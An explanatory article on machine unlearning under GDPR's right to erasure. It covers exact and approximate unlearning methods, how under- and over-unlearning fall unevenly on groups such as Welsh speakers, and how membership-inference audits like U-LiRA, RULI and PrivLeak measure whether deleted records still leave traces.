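# Uneven Machine Unlearning: When Approximate Forgetting Leaves Some Groups Identifiable and Harms Others

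## What does it mean for a model to forget too little or too much?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained machine-learning model, so that the model behaves as if those records had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026).

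An unlearning method may leave traces of the records it should have removed and, at the same time, damage what the model learned from records that should stay. Either failure can affect some groups more than others. A method with good average results may still leave the speakers of one language easy to identify, or make the model work less well than before for speakers whose data stayed.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

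A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a small batch of records, computes a loss (a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. All the records help set the weights, and the finished model usually contains no copy of any record that someone could find and delete.

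If a company erases a customer's file from its servers, the model it trained on that file last year doesn't change. The file's contribution can't simply be subtracted from the model, and Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give several reasons in *Machine Unlearning*. Each update builds on all the updates before it, so a record that appears early in training affects everything that follows. Batches are picked at random, so the same data can produce different weights on different runs. And nobody has an efficient way to measure how much a single record changed the weights of a deep network.

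The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy authorities, holds in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the developer never meant the model to reproduce them. The Board says that whether a particular model still holds personal data should be assessed case by case. Shrishak (2025) goes further in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report that the Board commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, arguing that erasure from an AI system requires deleting both the data used for training and their influence on the trained model.

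The legal basis is Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016). It entitles a person to have an organisation erase "personal data concerning him or her". According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a request needs one of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, and an organisation can refuse on one of five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. The Board counts erasure among the most frequently exercised data protection rights, and in 2025 made it the subject of a joint inquiry in which 32 authorities took part and 764 organisations answered questions. According to the EDPB opinion, if a developer has used personal data unlawfully, an authority may order the erasure of part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the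 authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate.

Article 17 gives this right to each person separately, so an average success rate is not enough to judge an unlearning method. Suppose 1,000 people ask for deletion, and a method removes all trace of 950 of them but leaves 50 detectable. The success rate is 95%, but the method has still failed 50 people. If all 50 speak Welsh, the overall rate also doesn't show that the failures fall on one group. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize standard evaluations for choosing the records to forget at random, which measures the average case even though every individual has an equal claim to be forgotten.

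### Exact and approximate unlearning

A deletion request splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the records the model must forget, and a retain set, which holds the rest. The surest way to comply is to discard the original model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. This new model is the retrained reference, and researchers judge every method that takes less compute by how closely the model it produces resembles the reference.

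Because training is partly random, an unlearned model cannot be expected to have the same weights as one trained without the record. Bourtoule and colleagues instead require that training on a record and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. A method that meets this standard performs exact unlearning, and full retraining without the record meets it by construction.

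Bourtoule and colleagues also found a way to retrain less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. It divides the data into separate shards, trains one small model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each record is used to train only one model, so only that model must be retrained when the record is deleted. SISA also feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last state saved before the deleted record was used. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times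 faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) dropped by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

Sharding must be set up before training begins, which rules it out for most large models already in use. Wei and colleagues judge full retraining to be prohibitively expensive for large language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", likewise calls exact unlearning rarely attainable at large scale.

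Approximate unlearning settles for less. It takes the original model and alters its weights until the result is close to the retrained reference, at a fraction of the cost. One formal version, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, borrows its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any one record can affect an outcome. For every set R of possible weight settings, it requires that

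Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ,

and that the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Few methods in practical use have such a guarantee. Proofs exist for simple models, but Wei and colleagues describe enforcing a formal guarantee on deep networks, short of exact retraining, as an open problem. Developers use heuristics instead and then test the results. Three are common.

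Gradient ascent adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) combines it with ordinary training on the retain set and takes smaller steps on the forget set, because ascent can make training unstable.

Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training without the forget set. This method relies on the model's performance on the excluded records decaying over time.

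Damping shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) describes a version that estimates each weight's importance twice, once for the forget set and once for the training data as a whole. It shrinks a weight only if its importance to the forget set exceeds its importance to the whole training data by a chosen factor, and the more specialised the weight, the more it shrinks. At the method's simplest setting, a weight 20 times as important to the forget set as to the whole training data keeps a twentieth of its size. The assumption is that such weights store particulars (who is in the photograph) while the others store general knowledge (that there is a person in it).

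All three are indirect because none computes what the retrained reference would look like and moves towards it, and the resulting model can be far from that reference. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) showed for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can leave the model further from the retrained reference than it was originally. The paper attributes this to statistical dependence between the two sets. Records to forget and records to keep resemble each other, but the method treats them as if they did not.

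### What the retrained reference still knows

Triantafillou and colleagues explain that unlearning should remove only the additional knowledge a model gained from training on the forget set, so getting a record wrong is not a reliable sign that the model has forgotten it. A model that was never trained on a record may still handle it correctly because it learned from similar ones. They illustrate this by deleting two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. A model retrained on the remaining data still recognises the deleted circles, because many other circles remain, but it fails on the deleted star because few stars do. Correct unlearning should therefore produce a model that also gets the circles right and the star wrong.

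The same paper separates this task from removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as everything a model has learned about making a weapon. In that case, the model should fail on every instance of the concept or behaviour, including those nobody listed. The paper proposes calling the narrower task "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the broader one, though most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both. A request under Article 17 calls for the narrower task, since removing one person's data is no reason to erase what the model learned from everyone else's.

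### Too little, too much, and for whom

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, define the two main errors record by record. They place each training record on a scale from 0 to 1, its membership score. At 0, the model's response to the record rests purely on generalisation, that is, on what it learned from other records. At 1, the response is fully fitted to the record, as one expects when the model trained on it. Two definitions follow:

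- A record in the forget set suffers under-unlearning if its score is above 0, because the record still influences the model.
- A record in the retain set suffers over-unlearning if its score is below 1, because unlearning has weakened what the model learned from it.

Taken literally, these definitions would apply to almost every record, so Wang and colleagues flag only scores that pass a threshold near 0 or near 1. Because nobody observes the true score directly, they estimate it from where the unlearned model's response falls between the responses of the original model and a model that never trained on the record.

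The two errors concern different records, and Wang and colleagues stress that they can occur together. For example, a speech recogniser's training data might include recordings from 200 Welsh speakers, 20 of whom ask for deletion. After unlearning, the model still transcribes three of the 20 deleted recordings suspiciously well, which is under-unlearning. It has also become less confident on many of the 180 Welsh recordings that stayed, which is over-unlearning. Stronger unlearning aimed at the three may well reduce its confidence on the 180 further.

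A model can over-unlearn without making any new mistakes. If its confidence in the correct transcript of a retained recording falls from 99% to 70%, it still gives that transcript, so its accuracy is unchanged, but it has lost part of what it learned from that speaker.

An outsider can detect under-unlearning by membership inference, which is judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Models tend to do better on records they trained on than on new ones, so the simplest test treats a low loss as a sign that the record was in the training data. More elaborate tests, such as likelihood-ratio tests, compare the model's output with what would be expected if the record had been in the training data and if it had not.

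The usual summary of such a test is the AUC, or "area under the curve". For a loss-based test, *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, describes the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. If two members have losses of 0.1 and 0.4, and two non-members have losses of 0.3 and 0.9, the member has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every member has a lower loss than every non-member.

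A low AUC after unlearning is weaker evidence of deletion than it looks. Shrishak points out that a well-built model may resist membership inference from the start, in which case passing the test doesn't show that the data was deleted. In one comparison in *UNO*, for example, even the best loss-based test would have been right only 53% of the time for every model.

A model can also over-forget a deleted record, performing worse on it than a model retrained without it would. Take one of the 20 deleted Welsh recordings. The retrained reference would probably transcribe much of it correctly, having learned from the 180 speakers who stayed. If gradient ascent has driven the loss on that recording so high that the unlearned model returns gibberish, the model now does worse on it than on a stranger's voice, which suggests that the recording was once in the training data. Wei and colleagues count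 both over-forgetting and incomplete removal as privacy breaches, since either makes the unlearned model distinguishable from the retrained one. The scale of Wang and colleagues stops at 0 and has no separate place for over-forgetting. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) calls this error on forgotten records "over-unlearning", a term Wang and colleagues reserve for harm to retained ones.

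Welsh speakers who never gave the company a recording appear in neither set, so none of these definitions covers them, but they use the product and notice when it gets worse. Their loss shows up as lower accuracy on test data, the records that the developer kept out of training. This loss often accompanies the other errors. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that when the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a method that degrades performance on it inevitably degrades performance on test data too, because the sample closely resembles data from people outside the training set.

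### What counts as a group

Wei and colleagues use "minority" for any under-represented subset of the training data that shares some value, whether or not the value is demographic. Their experiments include emails that contain phone numbers with rare area codes. A group in this sense may be an ethnic minority, the speakers of a language, one class of images in a dataset, or the few people who share an unusual postcode. This broad definition is useful because the mechanisms depend on how many similar records the model was trained on, and training does not take into account which similarities matter socially. But results for area codes may not hold for ethnicity, so anyone who applies a result from one kind of group to another needs to justify doing so.

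One group can have members in the forget set, in the retain set and outside the data altogether, so it can suffer every error at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared approximate methods in an earlier version of *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* and found that almost all of them unlearned some groups' records less completely than others', particularly where the groups differed in how hard they were to unlearn.

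### Separating the method's fault from the data's absence

Removing data can make a group's results worse even when the unlearning method works perfectly. With 20 fewer Welsh recordings, for example, even a perfectly retrained model will probably understand Welsh a little less well. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore defines collateral harm as only the damage that retraining would have avoided, and measures it as the gap between the unlearned model and the retrained one.

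This gives a way to split any change in a group's results. Score the original, retrained and unlearned models on the same test records from the group. Then

unlearned − original = (retrained − original) + (unlearned − retrained).

The equation always holds because the retrained score cancels out. The first bracket is the effect of the missing data, and the second is the effect of the method. Suppose accuracy on Welsh speech falls from 80% to 70%, and the retrained reference scores 76%. Of the total change of −10 points, 76 − 80 = −4 come from the missing recordings and 70 − 76 = −6 come from the way the developer removed them. A better unlearning method could recover the six points, but recovering the other four would take new Welsh recordings.

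The split also helps catch problems when the total change is zero. If the unlearned model had still scored 80%, the total change of zero would combine −4 points from removing the data and +4 points from the unlearning method. An auditor who compared only the scores before and after unlearning would miss this. The +4 matters because a model that outperforms its retrained reference on a group may still be using recordings it should have forgotten.

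Two retrained models that differ only in their random starting point will not score exactly the same, so the 76% should be an average over several runs. If an unlearning method's apparent effect is smaller than the spread between runs, it is hard to distinguish from chance. Because of this variability, Shrishak doubts that indistinguishability from a retrained model is the right goal. That objection has some force for a single pair of models, but much less for averages over many.

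The computation needed for retraining is the harder limit. Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, a developer who could produce the retrained reference for every request would not need it. Researchers can compute that reference for small models in experiments, but the operator of a large deployed model typically has only the 80% and the 70%, not the retrained model's 76%.

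## How does a membership test show whether a record was forgotten?

The strongest membership tests need dozens or hundreds of retrained models, while a direct comparison with a retrained reference needs only one. Researchers therefore run these tests on small models, and the results may not carry over to a large deployed model.

### From one output to a likelihood ratio

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a speech recogniser still holds traces of one deleted Welsh recording. The auditor first chooses a signal, a number computed from the model's response to the recording, such as the loss or the model's confidence in the correct transcript. Confidence can't exceed 1 and tends to bunch just below it, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, rescale a confidence p to log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out the high values, so that 0.99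 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

The signal means little by itself, because a model may transcribe a clear recording of a common phrase well whether or not it was trained on that recording. To learn what signal to expect in each case, the auditor trains shadow models, which imitate the model under test. The auditor trains half of them on the recording and then applies the unlearning method under test, and trains the other half without the recording. The auditor then measures the signal for this recording once on each shadow model and fits a bell curve to each half's values.

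Finally, the auditor takes the signal from the real model and compares the heights of the two curves at that point. The height of the "unlearned" curve divided by the height of the "never seen" curve is the likelihood ratio. Say that the signal averages 1 in the shadow models that unlearned the recording and 0 in those that never saw it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. If the real model gives a signal of 2, then

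ratio = exp(−(2 − 1)²/2) / exp(−(2 − 0)²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5.

A signal of 2 is 4.5 times as likely from a model that trained on the recording and unlearned it as from one that never trained on it. The probability that the recording was in the training data also depends on what share of the tested recordings were once in that data. For a signal of 2, the probability is 82% if half of them were, but about 4% if only one in a hundred was.

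Hayes and colleagues use the ratio because the statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test catches more true cases at the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the two curves are exactly right, but an auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of shadow models.

A likelihood ratio can also reveal over-forgetting. If unlearning lowers the average signal for the recording to −3, while models that never saw it average 0, a signal of −3 gives a ratio of about 90. A test that checks only for unusually good performance would rank this recording among the least likely to have been in the training data.

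### Never seen, or seen and then unlearned?

Researchers designed membership inference to test whether a model was trained on a record, assuming the model had not undergone unlearning. After unlearning, the test needs to distinguish a model that was trained on the record and then unlearned it from one that was never trained on it. The original test can miss information that an unlearned model still leaks about the record.

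Suppose the signal for the Welsh recording averages 4 in models that trained on it and kept it. A signal of 2 is halfway between 4 and 0, so the ordinary test gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. The same signal gave a ratio of 4.5 when the auditor compared it with models that had unlearned the recording. A signal of 1, which is typical of those models, gives an ordinary ratio of 0.02. That would be strong evidence that the model never trained on the recording, even though it did.

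Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted an existing likelihood-ratio test, LiRA, by running the unlearning method on the shadow models as well, and named the result U-LiRA. A record might also be in the retain set, meaning nobody asked for its deletion. Accuracy didn't fall when they added this as a third option, because retained records were easy to recognise. Most errors were confusions between unlearned and never-seen records.

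### One attacker for everyone, or one for each record

Building two curves for every record takes a lot of computation, so most earlier work on unlearning applied a single attacker to all records. The attacker is a rule that separates forgotten records from never-seen ones.

A membership test that applies the same loss cutoff to every record can fail for a whole group. For example, a speech recogniser's loss on English recordings might average 0.2 if it trained on them and 0.5 if it didn't, while the averages for Welsh might be 0.8 and 1.5. A cutoff of 0.35 would work well for English but would classify Welsh recordings as unseen even when the recogniser had trained on them, although training lowers the loss more for Welsh than for English. An attacker with a separate rule for each record could detect that drop, because each rule compares a recording's loss with the losses expected for that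 same recording with and without training.

To measure how much this matters, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then applied each unlearning method to every classifier 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images chosen at random from one class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets. For each image in the class, U-LiRA had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

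The single attacker learned from half of the forgotten and never-seen images and then judged the other half. It takes less compute than U-LiRA, and it had the advantage of learning from the outputs of the model it was attacking. Before any unlearning, both attackers were right more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two most successful methods were SCRUB, which trains the model's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forget set and match them on the retain set, and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero. Against these methods, the single attacker's accuracy fell below 60%, but U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. Measured as accuracy above guessing, the leak U-LiRA found was two to three times as large as the one the single attacker found.

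Results varied widely between images, which the averages did not show. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. Some retained images also became more exposed. After NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the attack did better than before on nearly 70% of the retained images in that class.

Hayes and colleagues attribute the unevenness to records being forgotten at different speeds. A method that stops when the average record looks forgotten stops too early for some records and too late for others. They saw this in PaLM 2, a language model they fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false answers. U-LiRA's accuracy on the private facts and false answers never dropped below 80%, however long unlearning ran. Its accuracy on the random strings fell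 after two passes of one method, then rose again as the model's loss on them overshot.

As a repair, Hayes and colleagues tried stopping separately for each record. They dropped each of the random strings from the procedure once its loss passed the average for models that had never seen it. The loss on many of the dropped strings kept rising, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

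The test result for a single model also depends partly on chance. For one image, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the data during training and unlearning. The attack usually classified these models, with high confidence, as having been trained on the image and then unlearned it, but it classified ten of them as never having been trained on it. Passing the test on one run therefore doesn't show that another run of the same method would protect the same person.

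### Average success and confident hits

Accuracy and AUC both measure an attack's performance over all records, but an attacker who wants to expose somebody may need only a few near-certain hits. Researchers therefore also report the attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate, commonly 1%. The true positive rate is the share of forgotten records that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of never-seen records that it wrongly flags.

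Two attacks with the same AUC can catch very different shares of the forgotten records at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose one attack scores a tenth of the forgotten records above every never-seen record, and the scores of the rest are indistinguishable from those of never-seen records. Its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it catches 10.9% of the forgotten records. Another attack reaches the same AUC by scoring every forgotten record slightly higher than if it had never been seen. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this attack catches just 1.6%.

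Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, built a testing framework called RULI around this measure. They also changed which records to test, because most records in a random forget set are hard to detect even before unlearning. RULI targets vulnerable records, which an ordinary membership test on the original model identifies with confidence, and places them among well-protected records in the forget set.

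With a random forget set from CIFAR-10, RULI's attack on SCRUB had an AUC of 0.52 and caught 3% of forgotten images at a 1% false positive rate. When the targets were vulnerable images mixed with protected ones, the AUC rose to 0.74 and the share caught rose to 8.5%. For gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.76 and the share caught from 7% to 22.75%. The two methods have almost the same AUC on the vulnerable images, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack caught more than twice as many images after gradient ascent as after SCRUB. These figures come from single runs, and with a few hundred never-seen records a 1% rate amounts to two or three false positives, so small differences between the figures mean little.

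The choice of records affected detection more than the choice of test. Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB and averaged the results over ten runs. On random images from one class, it detected 1.1% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Using RULI's test on the same kind of images raised detection only to 1.7%, while using U-LiRA on vulnerable images raised it to 8.6%. Both changes together raised it to 11.8%. Unlearned models were also less accurate than retrained models on vulnerable images that stayed in the training data, classifying an average of 65% correctly across the four unlearning methods, compared with 96% for retrained models.

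RULI also tests privacy and efficacy separately, whereas U-LiRA treats them as one question. Unlearning changes a model's answers even on records the model never saw, so a model can differ from the retrained reference without revealing whose data it unlearned. RULI's privacy test therefore takes both of its curves from unlearned models, which differ only in whether the record was in the forget set. Its efficacy test compares unlearned models with retrained ones. For ℓ1-sparse unlearning on the vulnerable images, the privacy test was right 54% of the time and the efficacy test 81%. An outsider who could query only the unlearned model would have learned little about who had asked for deletion, even though the model differed greatly from a retrained one. This weakens the case for counting every difference from the retrained model as a privacy breach, as Wei and colleagues do.

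### Correcting the AUC with the retrained reference

An AUC of 0.5 is the right target only if a model trained on neither the forgotten nor the never-seen records would perform equally well on both, which is often not the case. If the deleted recordings are clearer than the comparison recordings, even the retrained reference model will do better on them, and an attack will seem to succeed even though that model never trained on them.

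The remedy is to run the same attack on both models and subtract. Dividing the difference by the retrained model's AUC turns it into a proportion, which researchers call PrivLeak:

PrivLeak = (AUC on unlearned model − AUC on retrained reference) / AUC on retrained reference.

If the AUC is 0.65 on the unlearned model and 0.52 on the reference model, PrivLeak is (0.65 − 0.52)/0.52, or +25%. The forgotten records still look more like training data than they should, which is under-unlearning. If the unlearned model's AUC is 0.39, PrivLeak is −25%, a sign of over-forgetting. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.5 can also fail, because PrivLeak is −17% if the reference model's AUC is 0.6.

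These signs apply when the attack gives higher scores to likelier members. If it ranks records by raw loss instead, members tend to score lower, so every AUC becomes 1 minus its former value and the sign of PrivLeak flips. Comparing PrivLeak across papers therefore requires checking whether higher scores indicate members or non-members in each one.

Because PrivLeak is calculated from an AUC, opposite errors can cancel. If half of the forgotten records score above every never-seen record and the other half score below, the AUC is 0.5. If the reference AUC is also 0.5, PrivLeak is zero even though every forgotten record is exposed. Calculating PrivLeak separately for each group helps when one group is under-unlearned and another over-forgotten, but when both errors occur within one group, only a score for each record can reveal them.

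### From a successful attack to a bound on epsilon

An attack can also test a formal guarantee. The definition of approximate unlearning limits how much likelier any set of models R can be under unlearning than under retraining. Let R be the set of all models about which the attack concludes "this model unlearned the record". The probability that an unlearned model falls in R is then the attack's true positive rate (TPR), and the probability that a retrained model does is its false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

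TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

If δ is zero, ε must be at least ln(TPR/FPR). An attack with a 20% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate therefore shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. This would refute a developer's promise that ε is 0.1, which allows a true positive rate of at most 1.1% at the same false positive rate.

A successful attack proves that ε is at least a certain size, but a failed attack gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of every method. The rates are also estimates, so an auditor has to allow for sampling error, which can reduce the bound to zero when there are few runs. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) found that one standard procedure returned a bound of zero after ten runs even when the attack had made no mistakes.

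Their own audit, published in July 2026, gets more information from each run by testing many records at once. The auditor divides a pool of candidate records into batches and picks half of the batches at random. The model trains on the retain set and the chosen batches, but not the others, and then unlearns the chosen batches. The auditor guesses which batches were included, using only the unlearned model, and may abstain when unsure. Random guessing would be right half the time. A formula converts any accuracy above half into a lower bound on ε that holds with 95% confidence. The auditor then halves the result, because two unlearned models that are each within ε of the same retrained model can be up to 2ε apart.

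Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied this to certified methods, which come with proven values of ε and δ, and to heuristic ones, which don't. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The forget set was about a tenth of the training data. On CIFAR-100, they either drew it at random or took it largely from classes missing from the retain set.

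| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, split by class | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The values are lower bounds on ε, so higher numbers mean worse forgetting. They apply to the forget set as a whole, so they aren't comparable with the 3.0 above, which came from testing one record at a time. Evidence multiplies across records, so values for a whole set can be much larger. For example, the chance of calling 100 fair coin tosses correctly is 1 in 2^100, and the natural logarithm of 2^100 is about 69.

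The Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without the forget set, produced the highest bound in the audit. Its guarantee is proven only for convex losses, which have a single valley. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the guarantee didn't apply where the researchers used the method.

By contrast, the audit returned very small bounds for two methods whose proofs cover neural networks. For model clipping, which limits the size of the weights and adds random noise while it unlearns, the bound was about zero at every setting. The other method, rewind-to-delete, adds noise at its final step.

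The difference between certified and heuristic methods is real, but smaller than the audit results suggest. Certified methods leave so little trace of any one record that the auditor had to group the 4,500 candidate images into six batches of 750. With six batches and 100 runs, the audit's formula can't give a bound above about 3.2, even if every guess is right. For the heuristic methods each image was its own batch, which allowed far larger values. A bound near zero also doesn't show that the true ε is small. Model clipping received one even where its proof promised only an ε of 100,000, which is no protection. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say their auditor may be too weak here, and they found a much smaller gap between the certified ε and the audited one on simpler problems with convex losses. The formula also covers only the case where δ is zero. The heuristic methods weren't uniformly bad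 either, since ascent on the forget set was almost undetectable on Shakespeare.

### When the attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the model has forgotten the record or that the attack was poor. Running the attack on the original model first, where it should succeed, isn't enough to tell which. In the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the single attacker passed this check as easily as U-LiRA did but still missed much of what remained after unlearning.

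U-LiRA assumes that the signal follows a bell curve, but unlearning can change the shape of the distribution. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the signal for forgotten records had two peaks but nearly the same average and spread as the signal for never-seen records. U-LiRA was right 58% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the shape was right almost 80% of the time. For one real image from their experiments, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%. RULI avoids the problem by estimating the shape from the data.

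Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *SMI*. Many attacks learn to distinguish records a model trained on from records it never saw, and auditors then apply them to unlearned records. Sun and colleagues argue that unlearned records occupy a different region of the model's internal features from both groups, so an attack can classify them as never seen even if they don't resemble never-seen records. They prove that the attack's possible error grows with this mismatch. U-LiRA and RULI address much of the objection by including unlearned models among their shadow models, though Sun and colleagues think some mismatch remains.

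Their alternative, called SMI, models the forget set's features as a mixture of features from retained records and never-seen records, and estimates the share that looks never seen. It needs no shadow models. In their timings, one audit with the more accurate version took about four seconds, compared with 41 minutes to train a single shadow model. On fully retrained models, for which they take the correct answer to be 100%, this version estimated between 90% and 94%. For a small classifier on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data forgotten, it estimated 90% after retraining, 76% after SCRUB and 63% after fine-tuning.

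SMI is fast, but it describes only the forget set as a whole, so it can't show which person remains exposed. Its estimates stabilized only at around 200 records, and small groups may have fewer than it needs. Because it models the forget set as a blend of "retained" and "never seen" records, it also can't represent over-forgotten records, which fall outside the range between the two.

### Different attacks, different winners

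A weak attack can still be useful if it ranks unlearning methods correctly. Hayes and colleagues found in their experiment that the single attacker and U-LiRA ranked the methods similarly, and they suggest that a test that takes little compute may be enough to compare two methods.

In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (May 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of attack can change which unlearning method looks better. They compared two popular methods, SalUn and SFR-on, on CIFAR-100, with a forget set of either one whole class or a random 5%, 10% or 50% of the data. They prepared each attack on the retrained model and applied it unchanged to both unlearned models. They judged a method better if the attack's accuracy on its unlearned model was closer to the attack's accuracy on the retrained model. Under the strongest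 attacks, SFR-on was better at forgetting one class, 5% or 10% of the data, and SalUn was better at forgetting 50%. Under other attacks, the size of the gap changed, and sometimes the other method was better.

The two findings are compatible. Hayes and colleagues compared methods that ranged from nearly useless to fairly effective, and almost any attack can reveal differences that large. Two good methods differ less, so the peculiarities of the attack can determine which one scores better. A claim that one method forgets a group better than another is therefore stronger if results from several attacks support it.

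An auditor also can't rely on always choosing the attack with the best theory, because a simpler one may be more accurate. Chen and colleagues trained five shadow models for attacks that needed them. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with no unlearning involved, LiRA was right 74% of the time, while a simple cutoff on confidence, set separately for each class, was right 82% of the time. LiRA's likelihood ratio depends on how accurately its curves are estimated, and five models are far fewer than the 128 that Hayes and colleagues had for each curve.

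### Behind the outputs

All of these attacks except SMI work from a model's outputs. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) instead examined the list of numbers a network computes for a record just before producing its answer. They trained small networks on ten datasets of tabular data, such as census and medical records, and applied four unlearning methods. On average, all four passed the usual output checks, including a membership test that came within five percentage points of guessing.

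Cosma and Finke then measured how closely each record's internal numbers in the unlearned model matched those in the retrained reference. They compared the average match for forgotten records with the median match for retained ones. If unlearning had worked, the two should have been equal. Forgotten records matched less well for every method and forget-set size, and the difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations.

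The finding is more fragile than it looks from that count. The shortfalls were between 0.001 and 0.005 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a simpler analysis that pooled all the runs, every combination was significant. When Cosma and Finke replaced the median for retained records with the mean, only three combinations remained significant and five changed direction. The membership test that the models had passed was a plain cutoff on loss, so a likelihood-ratio test might have found something in the outputs as well.

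A second measure needs no retrained model. It measures how similar a forgotten record is to its closest match among the retained records in the network's internal representations, then ranks that similarity against the same scores for retained records. A rank of 0.5 means that the forgotten record looks like a typical retained one. For a network that classified faces by gender, the researchers used all the photographs of chosen individuals as the forget set. The average rank before unlearning was 0.94 when these photographs made up 1% of the data. After gradient ascent or fine-tuning, it was between 0.70 and 0.91 across the three sizes of forget set. Cosma and Finke interpret this as a sign that the network retained information about individual identities. However, forgotten records also ranked above 0.5 in retrained models on some of the tabular datasets, so a high rank can reflect the structure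 of the data rather than incomplete forgetting.

Cosma and Finke do not demonstrate a way for an outsider who sees only the tabular classifiers' outputs to exploit the differences. They expect the risk to arise when a company exposes a model's internal numbers, for example through a search service or by letting others build on the model.

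## Can one score show both kinds of error, record by record?

A single score can show under-unlearning and over-unlearning record by record, but the same value can mean different things for an easy record and a hard one. In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), which estimates each record's membership score from 0 (pure generalisation) to 1 (fully fitted), and used it to compare seven unlearning methods. In a 2024 version of the work, which used an earlier score called UnleScore, they also tested whether methods forget some classes less completely than others, and whether a forgotten class stays forgotten after later deletions.

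### Why a yes-or-no test fits partial forgetting badly

After exact unlearning, a record either helped to train the model or didn't. An approximate method can leave half of a record's influence in place, or a tenth, so Wang and colleagues treat forgetting as a spectrum. Membership tests produce a number, such as a likelihood ratio, before giving a yes or no. That number measures how strong the evidence is that the record was used in training, not how much of its influence remains.

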